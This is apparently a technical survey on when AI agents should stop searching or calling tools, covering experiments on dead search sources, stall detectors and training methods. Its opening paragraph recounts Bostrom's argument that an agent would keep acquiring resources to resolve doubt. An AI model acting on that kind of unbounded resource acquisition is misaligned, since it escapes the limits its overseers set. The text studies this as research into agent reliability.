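If calls are free, an agent may have no reason to stop even after it has finished its task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After apparently making them, it will always gain more from becoming surer of the count than from doing nothing, because it can never entirely rule out a miscount or a faulty memory. Bostrom worries that a very capable system would keep acquiring resources to reduce this doubt.

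Checking alone does not, on average, raise a sound reasoner's probability that the ten paperclips exist. It helps because the agent can fix any mistake it finds. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check finds an existing mistake with probability 0.3. A clean check makes a mistake less likely but never impossible, so the next check always has some value. This is the problem of searching for an object that may not exist, where the object is the mistake.

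Even a very small cost per check makes the agent stop eventually. If a check costs one millionth of the value of the task, the formula for $N$ gives 23 clean checks, and at one billionth it gives 42. If checks cost nothing, there is no limit. The cost must include everything the agent uses up, because otherwise the agent can keep going by using whatever is left out.

One of Ross's examples shows that there may be no best plan when only some calls are free. An object worth 10 is in box A with probability 0.1 and in box B with probability 0.9. If the object is in A, each search there is free and finds it half the time. If it is in B, a search there always finds it, but searching B costs 1. Adding one more free search of A before paying for B always improves the plan slightly, so no plan is best. A searcher who keeps taking the free search never gets to B and earns 1 on average, while one who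 searches A a few times and then, if necessary, B earns almost 9.1 on average.

Unlike a penalty for each call, a preference for early rewards can make an agent stop only if it gains something by stopping. An agent that values each reward 1% less for every step of delay still gets nothing by giving up without an answer, so any chance of finding one is a reason to continue. If it had a guess worth 0.5 and was calling the source from the nine-call example, it would submit the guess after 14 useless results.

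A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 12* suggests letting the system stop once it is 89% to 95% certain. This rule ends the checking when checks are informative. But if an agent is 60% sure and its tool returns only noise, it will never reach 89% by sound reasoning, so it also needs a penalty for each call or a limit on the number of calls.

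## What models do when a tool returns nothing useful

A rule that stops a run because of evidence or cost works only if the agent acts on what it believes. But most of the agents Zhang and colleagues tested kept querying a failed source after judging its results useless.

### A source that fails on schedule

Each agent answered HotpotQA questions in the ReAct format, with eight actions per question, including the one that submits the answer. During a failure, the search tool returned irrelevant paragraphs, as in the opera house example. Zhang and colleagues ran the questions under six schedules:

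| Schedule | What the tool returns |
|---|---|
| No failure | Real results throughout |
| Dead source | Useless results throughout |
| Recovery (three schedules) | One, two or three useless results, then real ones |
| Late failure | Two real results, then useless ones |

An agent does badly if it gives up after one useless result and the source then recovers, but if it never gives up, it uses all its actions on a dead source. Overall success is the average share of correct answers across the six schedules.

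The seven agents were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning to search. Sonnet 5 ran on 100 questions and the others on 300.

Zhang and colleagues asked the agents whether each result was useful or useless. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, as they did for the agents' estimates of success, so the question could not affect the run. Asking might have prompted judgments that the agents would not otherwise have made. But the open models often stated a judgment in their next thought without being asked, and it matched the answer in the copy 87% to 96% of the time.

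### Separating evidence from the clock

An agent that answers more often after five useless results than after one may be responding to those results, or it may answer more often just because it is further into the run. In a simulation, an agent that ignored the results and always answered at its sixth action still scored +0.5 on a measure that compared late steps with early ones.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories of the same length. Their *time-matched contrast* is

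$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results judged useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest judged useless, an earlier one useful}),$$

with both probabilities taken at the same step. Suppose that after five results one agent has seen nothing but irrelevant paragraphs, while another found a relevant page on its second search and then three irrelevant ones. If agents stop because of an unbroken run of failures, the one that has found nothing is more likely to stop, and $\Delta$ is positive. If they stop at a fixed step or at a deadline, $\Delta$ is zero. The calculation pools decisions made after three to six results and leaves out the final action, which is the last chance to answer.

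A negative $\Delta$ is harder to interpret because an agent that found a useful page earlier can base an answer on it. A further analysis therefore separated the effect of earlier useful evidence from that of the current run of failures. In the three smallest open models, each additional result judged useless lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so failures did not make stopping more likely.

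### What the agents did on their own

The six agents whose judgments Zhang and colleagues could analyse called a dead source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Four of them also called a page with the needed facts useful in 77% to 98% of cases when they first retrieved it, so they were not calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called such a page useful in only 57% of cases. Search-R1 called 89% of real results useless, so its judgments are little evidence that it recognised a dead source.

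Five consecutive useless judgments rarely led to an answer:

| Agent | Questions answered after five useless judgments in a row |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 |
| Search-R1 | 29 of 165 |

Answering at that point would often have helped. When the researchers made Haiku 4.5 answer from memory, it answered 114 of the 284 questions correctly. The three smallest open models were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered then, and at most 7% of the time if they continued.

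These runs also give a rough estimate of the chance of stopping at each step, which the theorems leave open. In a version capped at 16 actions with a dead source, Llama-3.1-8B answered 16 of 300 questions and Qwen3-8B answered 13, or about one answer for every 300 to 360 steps. If that rate held, an uncapped run would last hundreds of steps on average, but 16 steps are too few to show whether it would.

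Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to. Most of its judgments were not saved, so Zhang and colleagues instead compared how often it answered at the same step with a dead source and with one that failed late. It answered 12 percentage points more often with the dead source. The same difference was 8 to 19 points for the open models when the harness enforced a stopping rule. Even so, without that rule, Sonnet 5 used up its budget on 29 of the 65 dead-source questions that the rule made it answer in a separate run.

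The results may not carry over to stronger models. The study used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol to label the agents' written judgments, but did not test them as agents. *RetryBench* (2026) covers OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna models and GPT-5.4, but each episode contains only one recovery decision, so it cannot show whether a model becomes more likely to stop as failures accumulate.

### Telling the agent more

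Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the agents lacked some piece of information. They changed the prompt in several ways and measured $\Delta$ each time:

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
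| Stopping rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission to answer from memory barely affected the overall success of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier regardless of the evidence. When the source was going to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Its success on the dead source rose from 0.7% to 20%, but its overall success fell from 44.8% to 42.3%.

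With a stated budget, the agent was told that it had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and it could see how many actions were left. When the source was dead, the three smallest open models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. With a budget of 16 actions, they typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the dead source, but their success hardly changed. Qwen3-32B usually answered on the sixth action, or on the seventh with the larger budget, but it did so as often after finding useful evidence as after finding none.

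One prompt included a rule to stop after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B often answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Under another prompt, agents earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.05 points per call, the same values as in the nine-call example in the previous section. The three smallest open models still mostly answered at the deadline.

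Claude Haiku 4.5's overall success on 200 questions rose from 51.8% to 66.3% with a price, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule. It answered nearly every question, but a longer run of failures did not make it more likely to answer at a given step. The comparison somewhat favours the price because the runs with a price also corrected formatting errors that had lost the earlier runs a few answers.

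An agent might judge each result correctly but lose track of how many were useless, so the researchers wrote a running count into the conversation at every step and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. Qwen2.5-7B improved a lot, but it did so by answering early regardless of the count. The other two models tested were no more successful than under the enforced rule.

Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the share of dead-source questions it answered from 11% to 97%. But when the source was going to recover after two failures, the share of questions it answered before seeing a real result also rose, from 2% to 47%. Its average success over the four schedules tested rose from 46.4% to 54.0%. This gain came from answering more often, since $\Delta$ stayed close to zero.

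Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a slower backup search tool that always worked. On questions where the primary tool did not work, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by the fourth action 95% of the time, Qwen3-8B 73%, Qwen2.5-7B 49% and Llama-3.1-8B 17%. Llama-3.1-8B got only 5% of these questions right, compared with 50% when the primary tool worked. None of the agents became clearly more likely to switch as the primary tool's failures accumulated.

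### A rule that the harness enforces

In the last row of the table, the harness counts how many times in a row the agent judges a search result useless. After five, it sends the agent a message that search is unavailable and that the only remaining action is to answer. This makes $\Delta$ positive by design, so the test is whether the agents get more questions right.

| Agent | Dead source, unaided | Dead source, with rule | All schedules, unaided | All schedules, with rule |
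|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3% | 10.0% | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 14.3% | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 15.3% | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7% | 26.7% | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 38.0% | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Sonnet 5's overall gain could be due to chance. Search-R1 rose from 40.3% to 42.7% overall. The main results held for the four open models on 300 new questions. On FEVER, where a random guess is right half the time, the rule raised the success of the three smallest open models by 13 to 20 points. These gains come from answers given from memory, so they depend on what the model already knows, which can be out of date.

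Telling a model its budget often works as well as the rule. With a stated budget, overall success was 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 58.1% for Qwen3-32B, both higher than under the rule. But the rule saves calls. With a budget of 16 actions and a dead source, Llama-3.1-8B made 14.4 calls when told its budget and 5.2 under the rule. Combining the two raised Qwen2.5-7B's success to 37.5%, because the stated budget stopped it from answering too early and the rule stopped it from searching too long.

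Asking for a judgment after every result requires an extra model call each time. For the three open models that regularly state a judgment in their thoughts, a simple keyword program could extract it from those thoughts instead, and overall success stayed within about one point of the original rule's.

The rule fails when a source recovers late. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five using sources that recovered after at most three failures. When the source recovered after five failures, the rule forced an answer just before the first real result. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% to 19.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. The two weaker open models lost nothing because they rarely succeeded in this case. When the source recovered after four failures, the rule made little difference to most models.

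The rule also doesn't guarantee that the run ends. One "useful" judgment resets the count. If an agent independently judges each result useless with probability $p$, the average number of results before five useless judgments in a row is

$$\frac{1-p^5}{(1-p)\,p^5}.$$

If the model judges a result useless with probability $p = 0.97$, the rule takes effect after an average of 5.5 results. When the source returned the right pages with the supporting facts removed, Qwen3-32B judged only 76% of them useless, which raises the average to 12.3 results, more than the eight actions allowed. An agent may also fail to answer after the rule takes effect, as Search-R1 did in 74 of the 498 cases. In these experiments, the cap on actions guaranteed termination.

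### Repetition and excess searching in other tests

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by AI safety institutes and other government bodies in which two open models, labelled only E and F, attempted cybersecurity puzzles with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Model E made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row in 28.9% of attempts, and Model F did so in 12.4%. Both models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so greedy decoding, which Yao and colleagues suspected of causing repetition in the original ReAct runs, cannot be the only cause.

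When the testers made Model E's output more random by raising its temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, it made about 142% more distinct tool calls, but its average score fell by 39%. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling its token budget hardly improved its success.

An agent may also try to stop but fail to end the run. In one transcript that Seah and colleagues quote, the agent wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond to tool calls. The run continued, and the agent wrote the same thing on the next turn.

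In ordinary research tasks, the source works but many searches find nothing new. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents relevant to each question, so Liu and Zhu could tell which searches had found new evidence. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches added no new evidence, even counting any pages opened before the next search.

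| Agent | Correct answers | Median searches | Median searches after the last new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 19 |

These two are the most and least accurate of the six agents, which also included Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Tongyi DeepResearch. Incorrect runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but they found their last new evidence only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than correct runs did. Exact or near-exact repetition made up only 5% of gpt-oss-120b's query changes and at most 1.5% of the other agents' valid query changes, so a check for repeated queries would miss most of the wasted searches.

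On 366 questions where some agents found a document sufficient to derive the answer and others did not, the agents that found one were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. The agents should therefore not necessarily have answered earlier. On such questions, an agent that stops without finding a sufficient document saves calls, but it should usually report that it has no answer.

A question can also have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. The models included GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and several from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer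 from about 54% to 48%.

More than half of the average fall that Xie and colleagues found comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped by over 30 points. The other eight models dropped by about 2.5 points on average, so the harm to most models was much smaller than the headline average.

The six models examined declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, because people seldom write about things nobody knows. An agent that stops only when it finds such a document may therefore run for a long time.

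Each correct response cost 3.6 times as much with noisy results as with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues infer that the models searched more, but their cost measure also includes the length of the retrieved text, so longer documents could explain part of the increase. Three kinds of prompt encouraged the models to decline when appropriate. They raised the rate of correct refusals from 50% to between 60% and 63%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two percentage points.

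*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) tests whether agents stop acting when they should. Zhang and colleagues note that it uses a fixed search budget. In their experiments, a stated budget acted as a deadline, so an agent could score well on such a test by waiting until its last action to stop.

### Why agents keep searching

In the experiment with failing sources, the agents judged the results correctly, so misjudgment is not the main cause. It may matter more in real searches. When Zhang and colleagues used irrelevant paragraphs on related topics, the open models judged 84% to 97% of them useless, a smaller share than for unrelated text. Zhang and colleagues also cite *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026), which attributes deep-research agents' persistence with irrelevant results to distorted judgment.

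Even an agent that judges each page correctly can misread the question and search in the wrong place. Liu and Zhu describe a question about a state bird whose clues point to Idaho. GLM 5.1 thought a clue about a border with a neighbouring country allowed a foreign answer, so it settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues and named a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked American states one by one and found the correct answer, the mountain bluebird. Among runs that failed to find a sufficient document, 55% to 67% never reached a relevant one, so more searches along the same lines would probably not have helped.

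An agent may keep searching because it overestimates the value of another call, but this cannot explain the behaviour of all three models. Qwen3-8B did overestimate the value of continuing, whereas Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering immediately. Both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B usually kept searching even when they estimated that answering was better.

Liu and Zhu call the long tail of searches in failed runs "rational continuation under failed retrieval", because the agent continues when it still lacks an answer. Continuing is reasonable if calls are free and stopping earns nothing. Their explanation is weaker for the experiments that charged for calls, where the three smallest open models still searched until the deadline.

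Zhang and colleagues conclude that the missing step is *integration*, by which they mean turning accumulated judgments into an action. The results support this for their setting, since displaying the count did little but enforcing a rule based on it worked. However, calling the step integration does not explain why models lack it.

### What training changes

Training may partly explain this behavior. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final outcome and so encourages longer reasoning. In their tests of o4-mini, raising the reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response, while correct refusals fell slightly, from 46.6% to 45.4%. Search-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning on search tasks, but it didn't learn to use the evidence it found to decide when to stop. When its source returned nothing useful, it answered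 after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on deliberate tool failures. In some tasks, retrying the tool could work. In others, one tool was blocked and the agent had to switch to an equivalent. In the rest, every route was blocked, and the correct response was to stop and pass the problem on. An unblocked tool never failed more than twice in a row, so it always worked by the third attempt.

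On 402 new customer-service tasks with tool failures, the success of Qwen3-4B was:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% |
| Trained on failures | 26.4% |
| Original model with recovery notes in its prompt | 36.9% |
| Trained on failures, with recovery notes | 40.8% |

The notes listed alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often each kind of error was recoverable. They helped far more than the training did. Without injected failures, all four versions completed about 64% of the tasks.

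This test covers only tasks that the agent could still complete, so it does not show whether the model learned when to stop. The training reward makes it unlikely that the model did. A long run lowers the reward for a completed task but not for a failed one. If every route is blocked, an agent that stops at once can therefore receive the same reward as one that keeps trying different calls. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for stopping because such a reward could have taught the model to give up too soon.

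*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes a method for training models to recover from tool errors. When a tool call fails during training, the method adds simulated feedback and has the model attempt several recoveries from that point. This improved Qwen3-8B's error recovery by 5.7% and its overall accuracy by 4.0% on a benchmark of multi-step tool use. Recovering from an error is a separate skill from recognising that recovery is impossible.

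### Stopping too soon

Some agents stop searching too soon. Without a stated budget, Qwen2.5-7B answered at about a third of the decisions that followed one or two failed results. Stating a budget made it keep searching, which raised its success rate from 16.0% to 40.7% when the source recovered after a single failure.

Model F in the joint testing exercise often stopped with most of its budget unused. It gave up in roughly 40% of its failed attempts, compared with under 10% for Model E. On 45 of the 79 easier puzzles, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so many of its failures were on puzzles it could solve. Giving up was not always a mistake. Some environments had missing files or no internet access, so continuing with the same approach might have been pointless.

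Seah and colleagues estimated that the benefit of extra tokens levelled off before one million. They took completed attempts and calculated how many would still have succeeded under various token limits. This method cannot show what Model F lost by giving up, because an attempt it abandoned after 300,000 tokens counts as a failure at every limit, even if the model would have solved the puzzle with another 50,000.

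A cap on the number of searches can cut off useful searches as well as wasted ones. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, and a limit of 40 would have kept 97% to nearly 100%. They assume that an agent that has already found a sufficient document would give the same answer if stopped early. If some agents needed their later searches to check or combine what they had found, a cap would lose more correct answers than estimated.

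## Rules that detect a stalled search

A cap on searches applies regardless of what they return. Some harnesses therefore check for signs of a *stall*, a stretch of steps in which the agent makes no measurable progress. The signs include repeated calls, a draft answer that has stopped changing and searches that keep returning the same documents. Like the rule in the previous section that acts after five useless results, these detectors can fire too early or too late.

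### Repeated calls

The simplest detector counts consecutive identical calls and fires when the count reaches a threshold. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) applies this rule to a controller that overrides an agent's choices. When the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it hands control back to the agent, which finishes the run alone.

Applied to tool calls, the rule would catch Model E's repeated calls in the joint testing exercise. It would miss the ReAct agent that failed to clean a knife, because that agent cycled through six commands. Comparing each call with every earlier one would catch the cycle, but it would also stop a coding agent that reruns the same tests after each edit, even though rerunning them is often right.

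Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoop*, deal with this problem by comparing results as well as calls. Their detector fires only if neighbouring rounds use the same tools, with similar arguments, and get similar results. It scores the similarity of two texts as

$$\rho(x,y) = 0.55\,\mathrm{Lex}(x,y) + 0.45\,\mathrm{Jac}(x,y),$$

where Lex measures how closely the strings match, from 0 to 1, and Jac is the number of words the texts share divided by the number of different words in both.

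Small rewordings lower this score quickly. "Utzon Pritzker year" and "year Utzon won Pritzker Prize" have three of their five distinct words in common, so Jac is 0.6 and the score is at most 0.82. A query such as "award date opera house designer" shares no words with either, so its score is at most 0.55. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their detector counts a paraphrase as a change. The detector also misses exact repetition if the results vary. An agent that sends the broken index the same query three times still appears to be learning if the results are about a lighthouse, a snail and a football club.

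Agents often reword their queries in real searches. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed to know which university the film director Gregory Hoblit attended, but no document in its collection stated this. The agent searched for his name with "attended", then "education", then "alma mater", and went on like this for about 30 iterations.

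### Beliefs that drift away from the truth

An agent can also stall because it misreads what it finds. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of such stalls and a method, T3, which cuts off runs that have stopped making progress.

Let $s^*$ be the correct answer and $b(s^*)$ the probability that the agent gives it. Zou and colleagues measure the distance left to go by

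$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*).$$

With natural logarithms, this is 0 for an agent that is certain of the correct answer, 0.69 at a belief of 50% and 3.0 at 5%. They then compare two ways of updating the same belief after the same tool result, Bayes' rule and whatever the language model does. Let $c(b)$ be the average amount by which the model's update leaves $\Psi$ higher than Bayes' rule would. Their central assumption is that there are constants $m > 0$ and $c_0 \ge 0$ such that, once $\Psi$ is large enough,

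$$c(b) \ge m\,\Psi(b) - c_0.$$

The further an agent is from the truth, the more it misreads new evidence. GLM 5.1's search for a state bird, which ended in India instead of Idaho, fits this pattern.

The theorem says that once $\Psi$ passes a certain threshold, it no longer falls on average. A simplified version is easy to prove. Suppose every possible result has a probability of at least $\eta$ whatever the correct answer is. Bayes' rule can then multiply the probability of the correct answer by at most $1/\eta$, so it lowers $\Psi$ by at most $\ln(1/\eta)$ per step. Adding the model's error gives

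$$E[\Psi_{t+1} \mid b_t] \ge \Psi_t - \ln(1/\eta) + m\Psi_t - c_0.$$

The right-hand side is at least $\Psi_t$ when $\Psi_t \ge (\ln(1/\eta) + c_0)/m$. With $\eta = 0.3$, $m = 0.4$ and $c_0 = 0$, the threshold is 3.0. An agent that assigns the correct answer a probability below about 5% therefore makes no further progress on average, even if its tools work perfectly. Zou and colleagues call this set of beliefs a *belief-trap region*. Their full theorem has a more complicated threshold and also assumes that small changes in the agent's beliefs lead to small changes in its actions.

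The assumption about errors is empirical. Zou and colleagues found that the errors of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, did grow with $\Psi$ in a task where the model works out a person's taste in films.

A search can also stall because a broken tool returns uninformative results, which leave $\Psi$ unchanged even if the agent updates by Bayes' rule. A detector that checks only for lack of progress can catch stalls caused by the agent or the tool, but cannot tell which is at fault.

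### The truncation rule and its bound on false stops

A harness can't calculate $\Psi$ because it knows neither the correct answer nor the model's exact beliefs. T3 therefore tracks the set of answers that are still possible, $\mathcal{H}_t$, and a measure $d$ of how much each step narrows it down. In a number-guessing game, $d$ could be the count of numbers that the latest guess ruled out. T3 cuts the run at step $t$ if

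$$d(\mathcal{H}_\tau, \mathcal{H}_{\tau+1}) \le \Delta_{\min} \quad \text{for each of the last } k \text{ steps}.$$

A *false stop* happens when the rule fires although the agent is still making progress. To bound its probability, Zou and colleagues assume that a productive step makes real progress of at least $\rho$. The measured progress differs from the real progress by a systematic error of at most $M$ and by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The *margin* is $\rho - M - \Delta_{\min}$, and it must be positive. For a productive step to look useless, the noise has to be more negative than the margin. The chance of that is at most $e^{-\text{margin}^2/2\sigma^2}$, and it has to happen $k$ times in a row. The probability of a false stop in a given window of $k$ steps is therefore at most $\delta$ if

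$$k \ge \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\text{margin}^2}.$$

With noise of 0.5, a margin of 0.3 and an error rate of 5%, the required window length is $2 \times 0.25 \times \ln 20 / 0.09 = 16.6$, which rounds up to 17 steps.

The bound is very cautious. In this example, a productive step looks useless with probability 27.4% at most, so the chance of 17 such steps in a row is less than one in a billion. A window of three steps reduces the chance to 2.1%. But the 5% applies to a single window, and a long run contains many. With a window of three, the rule would wrongly stop a productive agent after about 65 steps on average.

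Independence between steps is the least realistic assumption. If an agent spends five steps reading a long document before it can rule anything out, all five look useless for the same reason, so a longer window helps much less than the formula implies.

### What T3 did in training

Zou and colleagues tested T3 by cutting training runs short, not deployed ones. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and learns from a reward at the end of each attempt. If an agent asks three good questions and then takes 50 useless steps, training may penalise the questions too. Zou and colleagues prove that enough useless steps at the end of an attempt can make a helpful early action look harmful on average. Cutting off those steps removes this effect.

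They trained Qwen2.5-7B on five puzzle-like tasks with three standard algorithms, called PPO, GRPO and GSPO. Each task had its own version of the rule. For example, one cut a run after three turns that ruled out no candidate circuit, and another after five questions in a row that a judge answered with "unknown". T3 brought more than marginal gains on 14 of 18 scores and reduced token use by up to 34%. The gains varied widely:

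| Task and algorithm | Score without T3 | Score with T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a film, GSPO | 14.7 | 55.7 |
| Guessing a number, GRPO | 61.3 | 91.4 |
| Identifying a circuit, PPO | 61.7 | 77.8 |
| Estimating preferences, GRPO | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Explaining a puzzling situation, GSPO | 36.6 | 37.0 |

Shorter runs may account for part of the benefit. On the circuit task, giving each run a 10% chance of ending at every step raised the score from 61.7 to 69.0, about as much as T3 with a window of two. At a 50% chance, the score fell to 13.2. T3 with a window of three or four did clearly better than random stopping at any rate tested.

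A deployed agent couldn't use all of these rules. The rule for the two film tasks cut a run when the model's estimate moved away from the person's true preferences twice in a row, which requires knowing those preferences. A version for the situation puzzles needs no such knowledge, because it compares the model's questions with each other. It converts each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cuts the run if the new question is too similar to any earlier one. This version scored 39.44, compared with 39.45 for the rule based on the judge's replies and 36.46 without cutting.

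### Drafts that stop changing

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* applies embeddings to the answer instead of the questions. After each round of drafting and criticism, the harness computes

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the current draft. It ends the loop when $d_t$ stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop ended after the fourth of six possible rounds.

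The paper proves that the loop ends, but only because of its unconditional cap. An earlier version of the project claimed that revision always brings drafts closer together and towards a single final text. The author, Sahil Shrivastava, withdrew that claim because no one has shown that language models satisfy the condition it requires. Shrivastava now conjectures only that the distances between drafts shrink on average. They did in the tests, but they shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs.

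On 60 HotpotQA questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than the full six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. Stopping after three rounds used 53% fewer, also with no detectable loss. Returning the first draft used 86% fewer and gave the highest quality of any practical method. A version of the rule that also asked a language model to score every draft used 129% more tokens than the full six rounds. For these short questions, a low cap on rounds was a better choice than the rule.

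Whether drafts settle can depend on the prompt. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it. The texts settled into a small region of the embedding space when the prompt was to paraphrase, but never settled when the same model was prompted to negate the text. A loop whose critic keeps calling for the opposite of the last draft could therefore run until it reaches its cap.

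Settling also doesn't show that an answer is correct. With a broken index, an agent may write "I could not find the year" in every draft, or it may keep writing "1998" from a faulty memory. The rule ends the run equally quickly in both cases.

### When new evidence no longer matters

Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, propose to stop when the next piece of evidence would make little difference. Their agent keeps a structured record of claims, conflicts and open questions. An operation $P_e$ adds a new item of evidence $e$ to the record $\theta$, and an operation $Q$ tidies the record by resolving conflicts and merging duplicates. The *order-gap* is the distance between the results of doing these in the two possible orders:

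$$\Omega(\theta; e) = \lVert Q(P_e(\theta)) - P_e(Q(\theta)) \rVert.$$

One rule compares the record an agent produces by tidying its notes before reading a document with the record it produces by tidying them afterwards. If the two records are the same, the agent has probably settled. The rule stops the run when the average difference between them, taken over a window of recent steps, falls below a threshold.

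The main theorem gives a condition under which a small gap near a settled record is not just the result of terms cancelling in the algebra. It does not show that the agent is near a settled record, or that its answer is right. Guha and colleagues report no experiments, only a worked example in which the agent has confidence $c$ and remaining uncertainty $u$. There, the gap is

$$\Omega = 0.9\,\alpha\,(1-c)\,u,$$

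where $\alpha$ is the relevance of the new evidence. The agent starts with $c = 0.2$ and $u = 0.8$. It reads one barely relevant item, two relevant ones and another barely relevant one. The average gap over the last two steps then drops to 0.022, below the threshold of 0.025, and the agent stops with a confidence of about 0.72.

The order of the evidence strongly affects when the agent stops. If the two barely relevant items come first, the gaps are 0.029 and 0.019. Their average is below the threshold, so the agent stops after two steps with a confidence of 0.28, before it reads anything relevant. With the broken index, $\alpha$ is zero, so the gap is zero from the start and the agent again stops after two steps, with its confidence still at 0.2.

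A flat signal can therefore mean either that the agent has settled or that it never reached the relevant evidence. To address this, Guha and colleagues add a *coverage check*, which requires the search to have some chance of returning a relevant item for every open question. The check is necessary but not sufficient for their theorem. It also requires knowledge of what the tool can return, so an agent that doesn't know its index has broken can't carry it out reliably.

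### Controllers that track missing evidence

Several controllers also track what an answer still needs. In AgentLoop, a model reviews the draft after each round and reports whether the draft is complete, what evidence is missing and whether another tool call is necessary. The controller then continues, writes an answer from the evidence it has, or ends the run.

In tests with two models on three sets of tasks, AgentLoop used up to 88% fewer tokens than the agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues compared it with. On ToolBench, a collection of tasks with many tools, removing the part that tracks missing information raised the average number of rounds from 3.4 to 7.4 and lowered accuracy from 94% to 61%. That version also lacked the step that combines the evidence into an answer, so the result does not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from worse stopping.

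AgentLoop is much less useful when the evidence doesn't exist. Missing evidence takes priority over signs of a stall, so the controller starts another round as long as the review reports a gap. With the broken index, it would continue until it reached the limit on rounds.

Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, stop a search when the retrieved text supports every fact in a list. For the opera house question, the list would contain who designed the building and when that person won the prize. A small model, which Roh and Han trained for the purpose, compares each fact with each new sentence. In the main test, an agent based on a model with 3 billion parameters had at most eight rounds of search:

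| Dataset | Exact answers, full search | Exact answers, HALT | Rounds saved, list from the answer key | Rounds saved, list from a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30.6% | 29.7% | 45% | 18% |
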